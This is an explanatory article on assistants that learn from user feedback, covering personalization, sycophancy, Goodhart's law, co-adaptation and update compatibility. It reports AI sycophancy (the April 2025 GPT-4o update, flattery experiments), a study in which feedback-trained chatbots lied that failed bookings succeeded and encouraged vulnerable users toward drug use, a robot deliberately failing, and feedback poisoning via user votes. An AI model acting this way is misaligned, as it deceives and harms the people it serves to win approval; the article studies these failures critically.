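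Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to separate general feedback from feedback specific to some answers before any training. Their software splits each user reply into parts and sorts them into three kinds. Fixes, such as a corrected fact, should change the model's default behaviour. Optional preferences, such as a request for a kitchen analogy, suit only some answers. Other parts, such as an unrelated request for a poem, contain no information about the earlier answer. In one set of real conversations, about 19% of the parts were fixes, 43% were optional preferences and 38% were of no use. One added module learns the fixes. A second checks whether an optional change would improve the finished answer.

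Adding both modules raised a 14-billion-parameter model's instruction-following score from about 66 to 70. When the second module was trained without examples of leaving an answer alone, the score fell to 58. As with Cursor's Tab, the system had to learn when to do nothing, though here the risk was too much intervention.

### Adapting to one user

Half the replies that Don-Yehiya and colleagues set aside as personal could still help an assistant that learns separately for each user. Kleine Buening and colleagues tried their method on a simulated user who liked short, casual answers. After 50 exchanges, the trained model's answers beat the original's more than 85% of the time. When the user's taste reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. The researchers warn that a user could also steer a model towards unsafe behaviour, since the method doesn't distinguish good feedback from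 bad.

Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, avoid retraining altogether. While a language model writes, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. UPSHIFT records these numbers for the first answer in a conversation and for a later answer that takes the user's comments into account, and subtracts one from the other. Averaging the differences over many conversations gives a direction, v, in which this user tends to push the model. For a new question, the software adds a small multiple of it:

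new state = original state + αv

The researchers tested this with 40 simulated users built from public LinkedIn profiles, each of whom had 60 conversations with the model. On new topics, another language model playing the same user preferred the steered answers. The best setting raised the score of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 1364 to 1605 on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, a gap that corresponds to winning about 80% of direct comparisons.

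Much of this gain may not come from adapting to the individual. When the researchers steered the model in a direction taken from a different user, it scored only 32 to 72 points lower than with the user's own. That comparison covered five users and used separate ratings, so the difference can't be subtracted directly from the gain, but it suggests that UPSHIFT partly learns what people in general ask for in a second draft. A single direction also can't represent a preference that depends on the task, such as wanting reports to be formal and emails casual. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that if a user likes unjustified confidence or flattery, the method will supply more of it.

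### Learning when to interrupt

*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop assistant that watches the screen and offers help unasked. To learn whether the user wants help, Coco treats engagement with a suggestion as approval and dismissal as a sign that the suggestion was a mistake.

With only those two signals, Coco could avoid every mistake by never offering anything, and it would then get no more feedback to correct this. Coco therefore also searches its records for missed opportunities, when it stayed silent but the user went on to repeat the same operation, get stuck or ask an AI for help. During idle periods, it uses all three kinds of evidence to rewrite its own instructions. In one researcher's own week with Coco, its rules changed from treating any visible "TODO" as a chance to help to staying silent when the user was only scrolling past one.

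Ten people used Coco for a week of ordinary work. The researchers scored it with

F1 = 2H / (2H + U + M)

where H is the number of helpful suggestions, U the number of unwanted ones, and M the number of times a user had to ask because Coco had said nothing. The average score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. For a single user, that would mean going from about eight errors for every helpful suggestion to about two. On the first day, six of the ten got no helpful suggestions at all, and all six got some later.

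This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group using a version that didn't learn. The score can also rise without the suggestions getting any better. With ten helpful suggestions, five unwanted ones and five requests, it is 0.67. If the user gets bored with Coco and stops making requests, it rises to 0.80. In a separate test on simulated users, the same underlying model found many more opportunities to help after adapting, but its false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 25%.

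Coco processes the screen on the user's own computer, and during the study it sent only counts of reactions elsewhere. A company that ran the same software on its own servers would have a continuous record of what its employees did on screen.

### Real users and simulated ones

Real people have used the trained versions of Cursor's two systems, Tencent's code completion, Meta's chatbot and Coco. Kleine Buening et al. and Li et al. trained models on real conversations but tested them on benchmarks. They tested personal or continuing adaptation only on simulated users. Misra et al.'s work on edits and Wang et al.'s steering method used only simulated users.

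Simulated users are easier to learn from than real ones. Li and colleagues checked whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, identified a problem, and was specific enough to act on. Simulated users gave fully usable feedback on 97% of tasks, and real users on 50%. After the researchers matched the kinds of task, the figures were 97% and 54%. A model that adapts to a simulated user in 50 exchanges could therefore need 100 or more with a real one. Real users may also be less consistent or leave without replying.

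## What goes wrong when an assistant adapts to the wrong signal?

When feedback differs from what people need, an assistant learns the wrong thing, and a better training method only makes it do so sooner. Sparse or inconsistent feedback, by contrast, slows learning. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, observing that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this happens.

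An assistant that adapts to its users can fail in four distinct ways. It can mistake noise for value, push a proxy until it no longer follows the goal, or change users in ways that improve their feedback, and people can game the measure. A company that confuses these failures will probably choose the wrong remedy. For example, collecting more ratings reduces noise, but if a chatbot's users like flattery, the extra ratings will only measure that preference more precisely.

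### Noise mistaken for value

Suppose a company tests twenty versions of a writing assistant and keeps the one with the highest average rating. Each rating is the version's true quality plus some error, perhaps because its testers happened to have easy tasks that week. The winner is probably better than average, but it was probably lucky too, since an unlucky version would seldom have come first. If quality and error are independent and both follow the normal bell curve, then

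expected quality = average + (rating − average) × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of true quality across the versions and E is the variance of the error. When the two are equal, the fraction is one half. If the average rating is 70 and the winner gets 83, its expected quality is 76.5, and half of its apparent lead is error. Next month's rating will probably be about 76 or 77, and a manager may go looking for the cause of a decline that never happened. With four times as many independent ratings for each version, E would fall to a quarter and 80% of a lead would be real.

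This is the mildest of the four failures, because the company should still pick the version with the highest rating. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that if goal and error are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, optimizing the proxy also raises the goal. But among the very highest scores, the correlation between proxy and goal falls towards zero, so ratings are little help in choosing among the best few versions.

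Noise cannot explain everything that goes wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports experiments in which researchers trained language models to score well with an imperfect "proxy" reward model, then scored them with a "gold" one that stood for the true goal. The gold score sometimes rose and then fell. If independent, normally distributed noise were the only problem, the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy score, only more slowly.

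### A proxy that parts from the goal

User approval is a good training signal while an assistant still makes obvious mistakes. Users reject wrong dates and broken code, so a model trained on their approval learns to get these right. Once such mistakes are rare, the easiest remaining ways to win approval may include agreeing with users and praising their work. Approval and usefulness then stop rising together, even though users haven't changed how they rate.

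Developers can guard against flattery by rewarding a weighted sum of accuracy and approval, with weight w on accuracy and 1 − w on approval. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.6 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.95. If w is 0.7, the candid answer gets a reward of 0.81 and the flattering one gets about 0.71. If w is 0.5, the candid answer gets 0.75 and the flattering one gets 0.775. The flattering answer gets the higher reward whenever w is below about 0.54.

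A developer can cross that line by accident. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.6 and approval 0.4, so the candid answer scores higher. If the developer adds another measure of approval with a weight of 0.25 and changes nothing else, accuracy's share of the total falls to 0.48 (0.6 out of 1.25), and the flattering answer scores higher. The two rewards are almost equal near the line, but behaviour can still change a lot, because enough training will make the model favour whichever answer scores higher.

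### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something like this happened to ChatGPT in the spring of 2025, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it in unusual detail. OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The company trains such updates with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This time it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and how recent its data was.

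The new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users try a new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their worries were about tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy explicitly. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good test results, and it chose to release the update.

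The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday the company began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually, may have combined to make the model more sycophantic. It believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI's account doesn't compare versions trained with and without each change, so we don't know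 how much the user ratings contributed.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because OpenAI judged the model by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and had just trained it on the same kind of ratings.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testers, and let some volunteers try new versions early. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had said that it focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help with flattery that people soon tire of. But long-term satisfaction is also a proxy, and people may stay satisfied for years with a chatbot that always takes their side.

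### How people rate flattery and what they do next

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured both ratings and later intentions in three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, people imagined a dispute in which members of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or didn't.

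People rated the replies that took their side 9 to 15% higher in quality, and were 13% more inclined to return to the same source. They also became more convinced that they were right. They were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship after the live conversations, and 21 to 28% less willing in the imagined disputes. When people wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had been flattered apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. A company with only the ratings would have concluded that the flattering chatbot gave better advice.

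The style of the replies did not significantly affect people's judgements or their willingness to make amends. Telling people that an AI had written a reply lowered their trust in it but did not weaken its effect on them. The experiments compared flattering replies with replies that disapproved of what people had done, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. As a result, they can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. They also measured mostly intentions, and someone who doesn't intend to apologize at first may still do so later.

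Flattery raised approval much less than in the business-plan example. If the flattering answer's approval score there were about 0.67 instead of 0.95, which is 12% above the candid answer's, it would win only when accuracy's weight was below about 0.19. This is somewhat reassuring for questions with checkable answers. But a quarrel with a friend has no answer key, and if both replies earn the same accuracy reward, any weight on approval favours the flattering one.

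Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy above agreement while remaining respectful, one to be mildly agreeable, and one to be strongly agreeable. The fourth got no added instructions. All four scored 53 to 54% on a test of general knowledge, but they differed when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. The study also collected ratings from 200 people, who each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version.

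| Version | Accuracy under pressure | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Told to be accurate | 81.9% | Lowest for respect and satisfaction |
| No added instructions | 59.6% | Not significantly different from the agreeable versions |
| Mildly agreeable | 44.7% | Not significantly different from no added instructions |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% | Not significantly different from no added instructions |

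On a five-point scale, satisfaction averaged 3.76 with the accurate version and 4.41 with the ordinary one. The strongly agreeable version did not raise satisfaction further, perhaps because the ordinary model was already agreeable. When a user said they really liked a piece of work, the ordinary model's feedback became more positive in 95% of the comparisons that were not ties. So a developer who trains on satisfaction has a reason to prefer the ordinary version to the accurate one, but these results give no reason to choose the strongly agreeable one.

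Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and ratings on different tasks, so people did not knowingly prefer wrong answers. They may have disliked the accurate version's manner. Which version people used also had little effect on what they did. They changed their opinions about equally often in all four groups, and when another 198 people used the versions for feedback on their emails, the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly. Flattery may do much more harm when someone is in a dispute over their own conduct than when they are writing an email about a pair of headphones.

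Some effects may occur outside the conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares a sycophantic AI with a neutral one given the same instructions on tone and style, and finds that the sycophantic one made dealing with other people feel harder over time. Users rating the chatbot would have no reason to mention this.

### Speed without checking

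Objective measures can diverge from the goal in the same way. Suppose a programmer takes 40 minutes to complete a change with an assistant and 20 minutes to check it, so she finishes eight in an eight-hour day. If she stops checking, she finishes twelve, and a dashboard of completed changes shows a 50% improvement. But if 5% of checked changes and 25% of unchecked ones contain a fault that takes two hours to repair later, the eight checked changes need 0.8 hours of repairs and the twelve unchecked ones need six. With repairs included, she completes about 7.3 changes per eight hours of work when she checks and 6.9 when she doesn't.

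The dashboard counts changes correctly but leaves out the repairs, which may come months later and fall to someone else. An assistant rewarded for speed could also learn to discourage checking, for instance by presenting one long change instead of several short ones or by leaving out its doubts. In Buçinca's earlier experiment, designs that made people think before accepting advice reduced overreliance, but they would score badly on speed.

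Studies of programmers show parts of this pattern. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) looks at hackathons, where teams build software to a deadline. Some participants liked to review AI-written code in small pieces, but under time pressure they accepted larger pieces with less scrutiny. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers say that pressure to be productive and a growing volume of AI-assisted changes tire reviewers, who then review superficially or not at all. Of those surveyed, 62% agreed that review had become less of an opportunity for mentoring, which a count of completed changes would not measure.

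Records of software projects show the same pattern. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) found that after the preview release of GitHub Copilot, an early AI code completion tool, the projects it supported added 17.7% more lines of code and submitted 4.3% more sets of changes for review, but each set needed more rework. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) found that projects that adopted Cursor developed faster and accumulated more warnings from automatic code checkers. Much of that increase came from having more code, so a project that grew as fast without AI might have had a similar problem. But the code also became more complex than its faster growth could explain. Today's tools are far stronger and may well write cleaner code, but they also write much more of it, and people still have to find time to check it.

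### Changing the person instead of the help

Besides changing what it produces, an assistant can get better feedback by influencing the person who gives it. If a user's beliefs or choices affect later ratings, a system trained to maximize total reward has an incentive to change them. The simulated robot deliberately failed at handling plastic bottles to lower people's trust, which improved the team's score. A chatbot trained on ratings could similarly influence its users to get higher ratings.

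Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether ordinary training could produce such behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its maker had already trained to be safe, and used other language models to simulate users. In each round, the chatbot held many conversations, and the simulated users gave the best ones a thumbs-up and the worst a thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the chatbot on these labels with KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad rather than from compared pairs, and repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

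In one setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it in the short term and gave higher ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. In another setting, the chatbot had to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

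In the best-known result, users in therapy-like conversations told a chatbot about a temptation such as drug use. The researchers made only some users vulnerable, meaning that those users would reward the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. Even when just 2% were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognize them from details of their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

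A hypothetical example shows why training can lead to this. Suppose vulnerable users rate encouragement 0.9 on average and honest advice 0.3, while other users rate encouragement 0.2 and honest advice 0.8.

| What the chatbot does | Average rating when 2% are vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 0.214 |
| Advises everyone honestly | 0.790 |
| Encourages only vulnerable users | 0.802 |

The selective policy has the highest reward, so a system that can tell the users apart will tend towards it. Its average reward is only 0.012 higher than the honest policy's, and a company that watched the average would see a small, welcome improvement. Like the personalized assistants in earlier experiments, the system has learned which answer suits which person, but here the ratings are a poor measure of what suits them.

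Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of fix. They mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. It did improve the chatbot's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made the chatbot look safer than it was. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced harm, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, which the filter could recognize, and learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder to recognize.

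These results show what training on ratings can do, but not how often it happens. The researchers used simulated users instead of real people and designed them to reward bad behaviour. They argue that a small minority of such users is plausible, and that 2% was enough to produce the effect. They also describe the setting in which users try something harmful as unrealistic. Similar behaviour appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all the models tested are now old and small. Training over longer conversations was too unstable to increase the harm, so these experiments didn't test slower kinds of influence, such as making users more dependent on the assistant.

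### People who game the measure

People can also distort a signal on purpose. An air traffic controller who always reports low effort to keep alerts on the screen is doing so for a good reason. Others distort a signal because an employer has turned the measure into a target.

In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese medical-device company that gave about 5,000 employees an AI assistant for finding internal information. In the first month only 14.8% tried it, so the company required everyone to send at least 200 queries a month and threatened repeat offenders with fines. The rule got another 31.2% to use the assistant for the first time in the following month. But 12% of active users sent exactly 200 queries, 95% sent no more than 220, and activity surged just before the monthly deadline. Of all the queries, 31% were exact repeats or had nothing to do with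 work.

After complaints, the company halved the target. Branches made the change at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had switched with those that hadn't. The lower target cut usage by 29 queries per person a month, or 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop. Sales staff's monthly sales rose by 7%. That seems a large gain from the time saved by skipping 29 queries, and the branches that switched early weren't chosen at random, so something else may have contributed. There is much stronger evidence that the higher target mostly added repeated or off-task queries.

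Meta and Amazon ranked employees by how many tokens their AI tools processed, but soon scrapped the tracking after staff gave bots useless tasks (Fortune, 2026). If an assistant learned from such records, the gaming would distort its behavior as well as managers' usage reports. For example, if employees often repeated a question on the last day of the month to raise their token counts, the assistant would wrongly learn that they want it answered several times.

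Users of consumer products do this too, often just to get better service. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) describes a laboratory experiment on music recommendations and an accompanying survey, in which about 47% of participants clearly reported changing their behaviour on their own platforms to influence what the algorithm would show them. Someone might skip a song they enjoy because they don't want more like it. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) models this as a repeated game between a user and a platform. Such behaviour can help the platform at first, since users are in effect telling it what they want. Later it corrupts the data, which reflect how people respond to the current algorithm, so the platform can't predict what they would do under a different one.

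A few users want to do damage. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because hostile users had got it to post offensive messages (*Large Language Models as Search Engines*, 2025). More recently, *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user's prompts and votes can change what a feedback-trained model tells everybody, for example by getting it to report false financial news. Feedback can also be harmful when the user isn't trying to do damage. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes a real user who praised a chatbot for an answer that broke its safety rules. A system that trained on all praise would have learned to give more answers like it.

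### Whether real users would notice

The GPT-4o episode partly supports the view of Cursor's engineers that real users expose reward hacks, since a few days of general use revealed a problem that OpenAI's tests had missed. But the people in the A/B test were real users too, and their approval was one reason for the release. General use may have revealed more because it involved more people, or because some of them posted complaints with the whole conversation, which gives more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

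Users can report a hack only if they notice it, and a report is most useful if it comes soon. A programmer sees within seconds that a coding agent has asked a pointless question. Someone whose chatbot lied about a flight may give it a thumbs-up and learn the truth at the airport a month later, after the rating has entered the training data. The vulnerable users in the simulated therapy conversations were pleased with their answers, and nobody else saw them. When a programmer skips a check, the person harmed may be a colleague who never used the assistant and has no way to rate it.

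Williams and colleagues could count the lies exactly because they knew that every booking in their simulation had failed. A company with a real booking assistant has much of the same information in its logs. It could compare what the booking tool returned with what the chatbot told the customer, and find the lies before the customer travels.

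## What changes when the person is learning at the same time?

While an assistant learns about its user, the user also learns about the assistant. A programmer, for example, learns which suggestions need checking. Because both keep changing in response to each other, last month's records may not describe either of them accurately. The two can learn to work together, but they can also overcorrect, and people can lose skills or knowledge that the assistant does not have.

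### Correcting the same mistake twice

Suppose a user wants emails of 200 words, but a writing assistant's drafts come out 100 words longer than requested. The user can ask for fewer words, and the assistant can learn to write less. Let a be the share of the gap that the user closes after each draft, and b the share that the assistant closes. If both respond at once,

new gap = (1 − a − b) × old gap

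If a is 0.8, b is 0.7 and a draft is 100 words too long, the user asks for 80 fewer words and the assistant cuts another 70 on its own, so the next draft is 50 words too short. The one after that is 25 words too long. Both reacted sensibly, since the user alone would have reduced the original gap to 20 words and the assistant alone to 30.

The gap closes smoothly when a + b is below 1. Between 1 and 2 it overshoots but still shrinks, and above 2 it grows with every draft. As long as neither side corrects more than the whole gap, the total can't exceed 2, so it may seem that things get steadily worse only if somebody overreacts. But delays make the pair much less stable. If both respond to the draft before last, perhaps because the assistant updates overnight and the user works from an old template, then

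new gap = latest gap − (a + b) × previous gap

and the swings grow whenever a + b is above 1. The same user and assistant, who would have settled down within a few drafts, now get further and further from 200 words.

Even if the user and the assistant settle into a stable pattern, it may not work for anyone else. Without the delay, the user in the example eventually asks for about 147 words and the assistant adds about 53. The emails are the right length, but a colleague who borrows the assistant and asks for 200 words will get about 253.

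The assistant and the user can avoid overcorrecting by learning at different speeds. If the assistant closes only 10% of the gap each time, the next draft is 10 words too long instead of 50 too short. They can also take turns, which changes the multiplier to (1 − a)(1 − b) and leaves a gap of 6 words. The assistant can instead announce its changes, which works equally well without the wait. If the user knows that the next draft will already be 70 words shorter, they need to correct only the other 30, and closing 80% of that also leaves 6.

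*What it takes to control AI by design* describes a human-AI system with a stable mode and an adaptive mode, which is one way for the person and the AI to take turns adapting. *What it takes to control AI by design human learning* also describes a separate feedback loop for each mode, in a system based on people continuing to learn as the AI does. For an air traffic control assistant, this could mean changing the rule for hiding alerts only between shifts, after a briefing.

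In the email example both sides can see the gap, but often only the person knows what they want. An exoskeleton, a powered frame worn on the body, may adjust to reduce the energy its wearer uses in walking, while the wearer changes their gait in response. Designers usually try to infer the person's goal from their behaviour. Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, point out that this inference can be hard to compute, have no clear answer or depend heavily on small differences in the data. They instead treat the person and machine as players in a repeated game, and give the machine a learning algorithm that reaches the outcome the person would choose.

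### Experiments in which both sides learn

Few researchers have studied people and AI learning at the same time. In 23 of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed, the person and the AI interacted once and neither adapted. Only the AI adapted in 8 works, only the person in 12, and both in 7. Only 11 works observed more than one episode, so the rest could not show whether a pair would develop a good routine.

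Christensen and Estepp, two of the researchers behind the Air Force workload classifier, ran one of the longer experiments. In *Coadaptive Aiding and Automation Enhance Operator Performance*, people controlled several remotely piloted aircraft in a simulator on three days within one week. For some participants or sessions, the system switched on help in response to body signals. In the comparison conditions, people switched on the same help themselves or went without it. The system updated itself from the body signals as it ran. Meanwhile, participants were getting used to the help, which could change their brain activity, one of the system's inputs.

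The share of targets that people engaged successfully did not differ significantly between the conditions on the first two days. On the third day, it was highest when body signals controlled the help. A one-day experiment would therefore have found no benefit. However, the experiment did not include a system that responded to body signals without updating itself, so people may just have needed three days to get used to help that turned on and off automatically. The finding also needs to be replicated, because the advantage appeared on only one of the three days.

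In a second design, experts and software teach each other to classify messages. *Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning* (2023; journal issue 2026), by Dov Te'eni and colleagues, describes Fusion, a system they developed with posts from online forums about drug trafficking and hacker attacks. The expert and the model repeatedly exchange feedback, and each uses the content of the other's corrections to revise how it defines the categories. For example, an expert might tell the model that a slang word refers to a drug, and the model might show the expert that the same word often appears in harmless posts.

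*The Design of Reciprocal Learning between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier paper on Fusion by Zagalsky, Te'Eni and colleagues, found that experts improved the model's classifications over time while both the experts and the model developed their understanding of the categories. The later work added two experiments that tracked human and machine learning over eight rounds. Agreement between expert and model would be a poor measure of success here, because it can increase when they adopt each other's mistakes. Testing each separately on messages with known answers would detect this.

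Researchers also have to distinguish joint learning from ordinary practice. In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026) first had 35 people classify ships as friendly, uncertain or suspect without AI, in four 12-minute scenarios. They were correct about 81% of the time and did not improve significantly from one scenario to the next. The planned assistant will learn from people's decisions and estimate its own reliability. If a later group improves while working with it, practice alone will be a less likely explanation. However, one scenario was easier than two of the others, so the order will still have to vary between participants.

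### Who should follow whom

When a person and a robot can each change plans to suit the other, one of them has to adapt first. A 2016 model of this problem by Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues assumes that people remember only the robot's recent actions and differ in how willing they are to change their own plan. The robot infers how willing a person is from that person's moves. It guides adaptable people towards a better plan they did not know about, and adopts the plan of people who won't switch, to keep their trust. Teams in the experiments became significantly more effective, and people's ratings of trust were comparable to those under an established training method in which person and robot swap roles.

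Emma van Zoelen and colleagues (2021) catalogued what people and robots do as they adapt to each other. Successful patterns include taking the initiative and waiting for the partner to act. Each works only if the partner does the opposite, because if both wait, they make no progress.

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) trained AI agents to work with a partner who is also adapting, using a cooking game. Two players must agree on one of three salads without talking, and each adds one ingredient. If one starts a potato salad and the other a tomato salad, and each then switches to match the other, they still disagree. The researchers warn that mutual adaptation may "oscillate or drift", much as the length of the emails did.

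Agents trained together in pairs succeeded in every game with their training partner, but in only 18.75% of games with partners they had not trained with. Even agents that had learned to make the same salad often failed together, because each pair had developed its own arbitrary signals. The user who asks for 147 words to get 200 has a similar private arrangement with the assistant.

NestRL avoids this by letting only one side learn at a time. The researchers first trained a group of agents to adapt to simple, hand-designed partners that never adapt. They then froze that group and trained the final agent to work with it. The frozen agents had learned to wait, committing to a salad after their partner in 85.5% of games, so the final agent learned to lead. It committed first in about 80% of games, and when it did, its partner adopted the same salad 84% of the time. Agents trained only with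 unchanging partners committed first in 23 to 46% of games and often deadlocked.

In a harder version of the game, some partners could make only certain salads. The final agent learned to pick up one ingredient and hold it, and the partner's reaction gave it a clue about which salads the partner could make. When the partner couldn't use the ingredient, the agent switched to a suitable salad in 61% of games.

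NestRL succeeded in 82% of games with new simulated partners that adapted, compared with 63% for the same agent trained only with unchanging partners. Five other designs also did better after the new training, and some beat NestRL, so the order of training seems to matter more than the agent's design.

Twenty-five people then played two rounds of five games with NestRL and two with PACE, a rival agent. They delivered a salad in 79.6% of games with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE. Success rose during a round with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE, and people felt less time pressure with NestRL. NestRL responded to the moves each person had made so far, while the person learned from its moves. This is good evidence that an agent can learn in advance how to work with somebody who adapts, but it does not show what would happen over months if an assistant kept retraining on the same person.

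Biswas and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Loftin and Oliehoek that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible partner that adapts. The NestRL training assumes that people reason about their partner in a fairly orderly way. A person who switches salads out of boredom, or because the last game went badly, does not fit that assumption.

### When a more accurate update hurts the team

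People who use an assistant long enough learn where it makes mistakes, but an update can make that knowledge wrong. Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that a more accurate model can therefore make the person and AI perform worse together. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that developers should take this into account.

Suppose an assistant that extracts figures from invoices gets 80 of every 100 right. Its 20 errors are all on handwritten invoices, so an accountant accepts the printed ones and reads the 20 handwritten ones herself, getting 18 right. Together they get 98 right. An update then raises the assistant's accuracy to 90, with five errors on handwritten invoices and five on printed ones. If the accountant keeps working as before, she still gets 18 of the handwritten invoices right but accepts the five errors on printed ones, so the total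 falls to 93.

Bansal and colleagues measure this danger with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

In the example it is 75/80, or 94%. A different update might get only 86 invoices right but make all its errors on handwritten ones. Its compatibility would be 100%, and the accountant and assistant would still get 98 right. Developers can train for this by adding a penalty for new errors to the usual measure of loss:

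total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

A larger λ makes the model preserve more of the old version's correct answers, but usually lowers overall accuracy somewhat. Compatibility shouldn't always take priority. If the new version were right on 99 of 100 invoices, the accountant would do better to accept every answer than to spend time on her old habits. Compatibility matters most when errors are common enough to check for and follow a pattern that people can learn.

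How often the assistant changes also matters. Cursor can release a new version of its coding agent every five hours, which is probably too little time for a programmer to notice a new kind of error, let alone learn when to expect it. Frequent small updates may also add up to a large change, even if each is highly compatible with the last. Ten updates that each preserve 98% of the previous version's correct answers could together lose up to about 18% of the original ones.

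People who don't know about an update will be slow to detect it even if they reason well. Suppose a user has seen an assistant get 95 of 100 answers right, and then an unannounced update lowers its accuracy to 80%. After 20 more answers, 16 of them right, the record is 111 out of 120, so the user expects it to be right 92.5% of the time. A user who knew about the update might give the old record only as much weight as ten answers, and would then expect 85%.

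Real people may not revise their expectations in this way. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) re-analyses data from 240 people who each made 30 decisions with an AI's help, on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. It aims to separate inertia, where people's stated expectations stay the same, from learning. A designer who looks only at averages could miss this difference. If expectations rise by two points on average after a success, everyone may have raised theirs a little, or one person in five may have raised theirs by ten points while the rest kept theirs the same.

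Earlier research summarized in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) found that users often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse. Telling them that the model has changed can help repair trust after failures. But if the notice says only "updated", the accountant still has to discover the errors on printed invoices herself. A few examples that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong would be more useful to her.

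### When everyone learns the same thing

People can also become less useful to an AI as they work with it. Andreas Fügener and colleagues (2021) studied "unique human knowledge", which is what people know that the AI does not. In their experiments, people who received an AI's advice became more accurate individually, but their answers became more alike and they contributed less knowledge of their own. Moghaddam and Alipour list this as a main risk of letting people adapt to an AI.

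The loss is greatest for groups. Suppose three doctors are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes. A majority vote is then right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If an AI's advice raises each doctor's accuracy to 75% but leads all three to give the same answer every time, the vote is also right only 75% of the time. The group then does worse than before, even though each doctor has improved. Fügener and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated groups from their experimental data, and suggested personalizing the advice so that people would not all give the same answers.

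Their AI did not learn from the people it advised. If it does, a shortage of independent answers affects the AI as well. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (2024) considers a company that trains each new model on decisions people made with the help of the previous one, without knowing which decisions were right. In simplified form, let q be the model's accuracy and H(q) the accuracy of people who use it. If the next model imitates those people perfectly, then

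new q = H(q)

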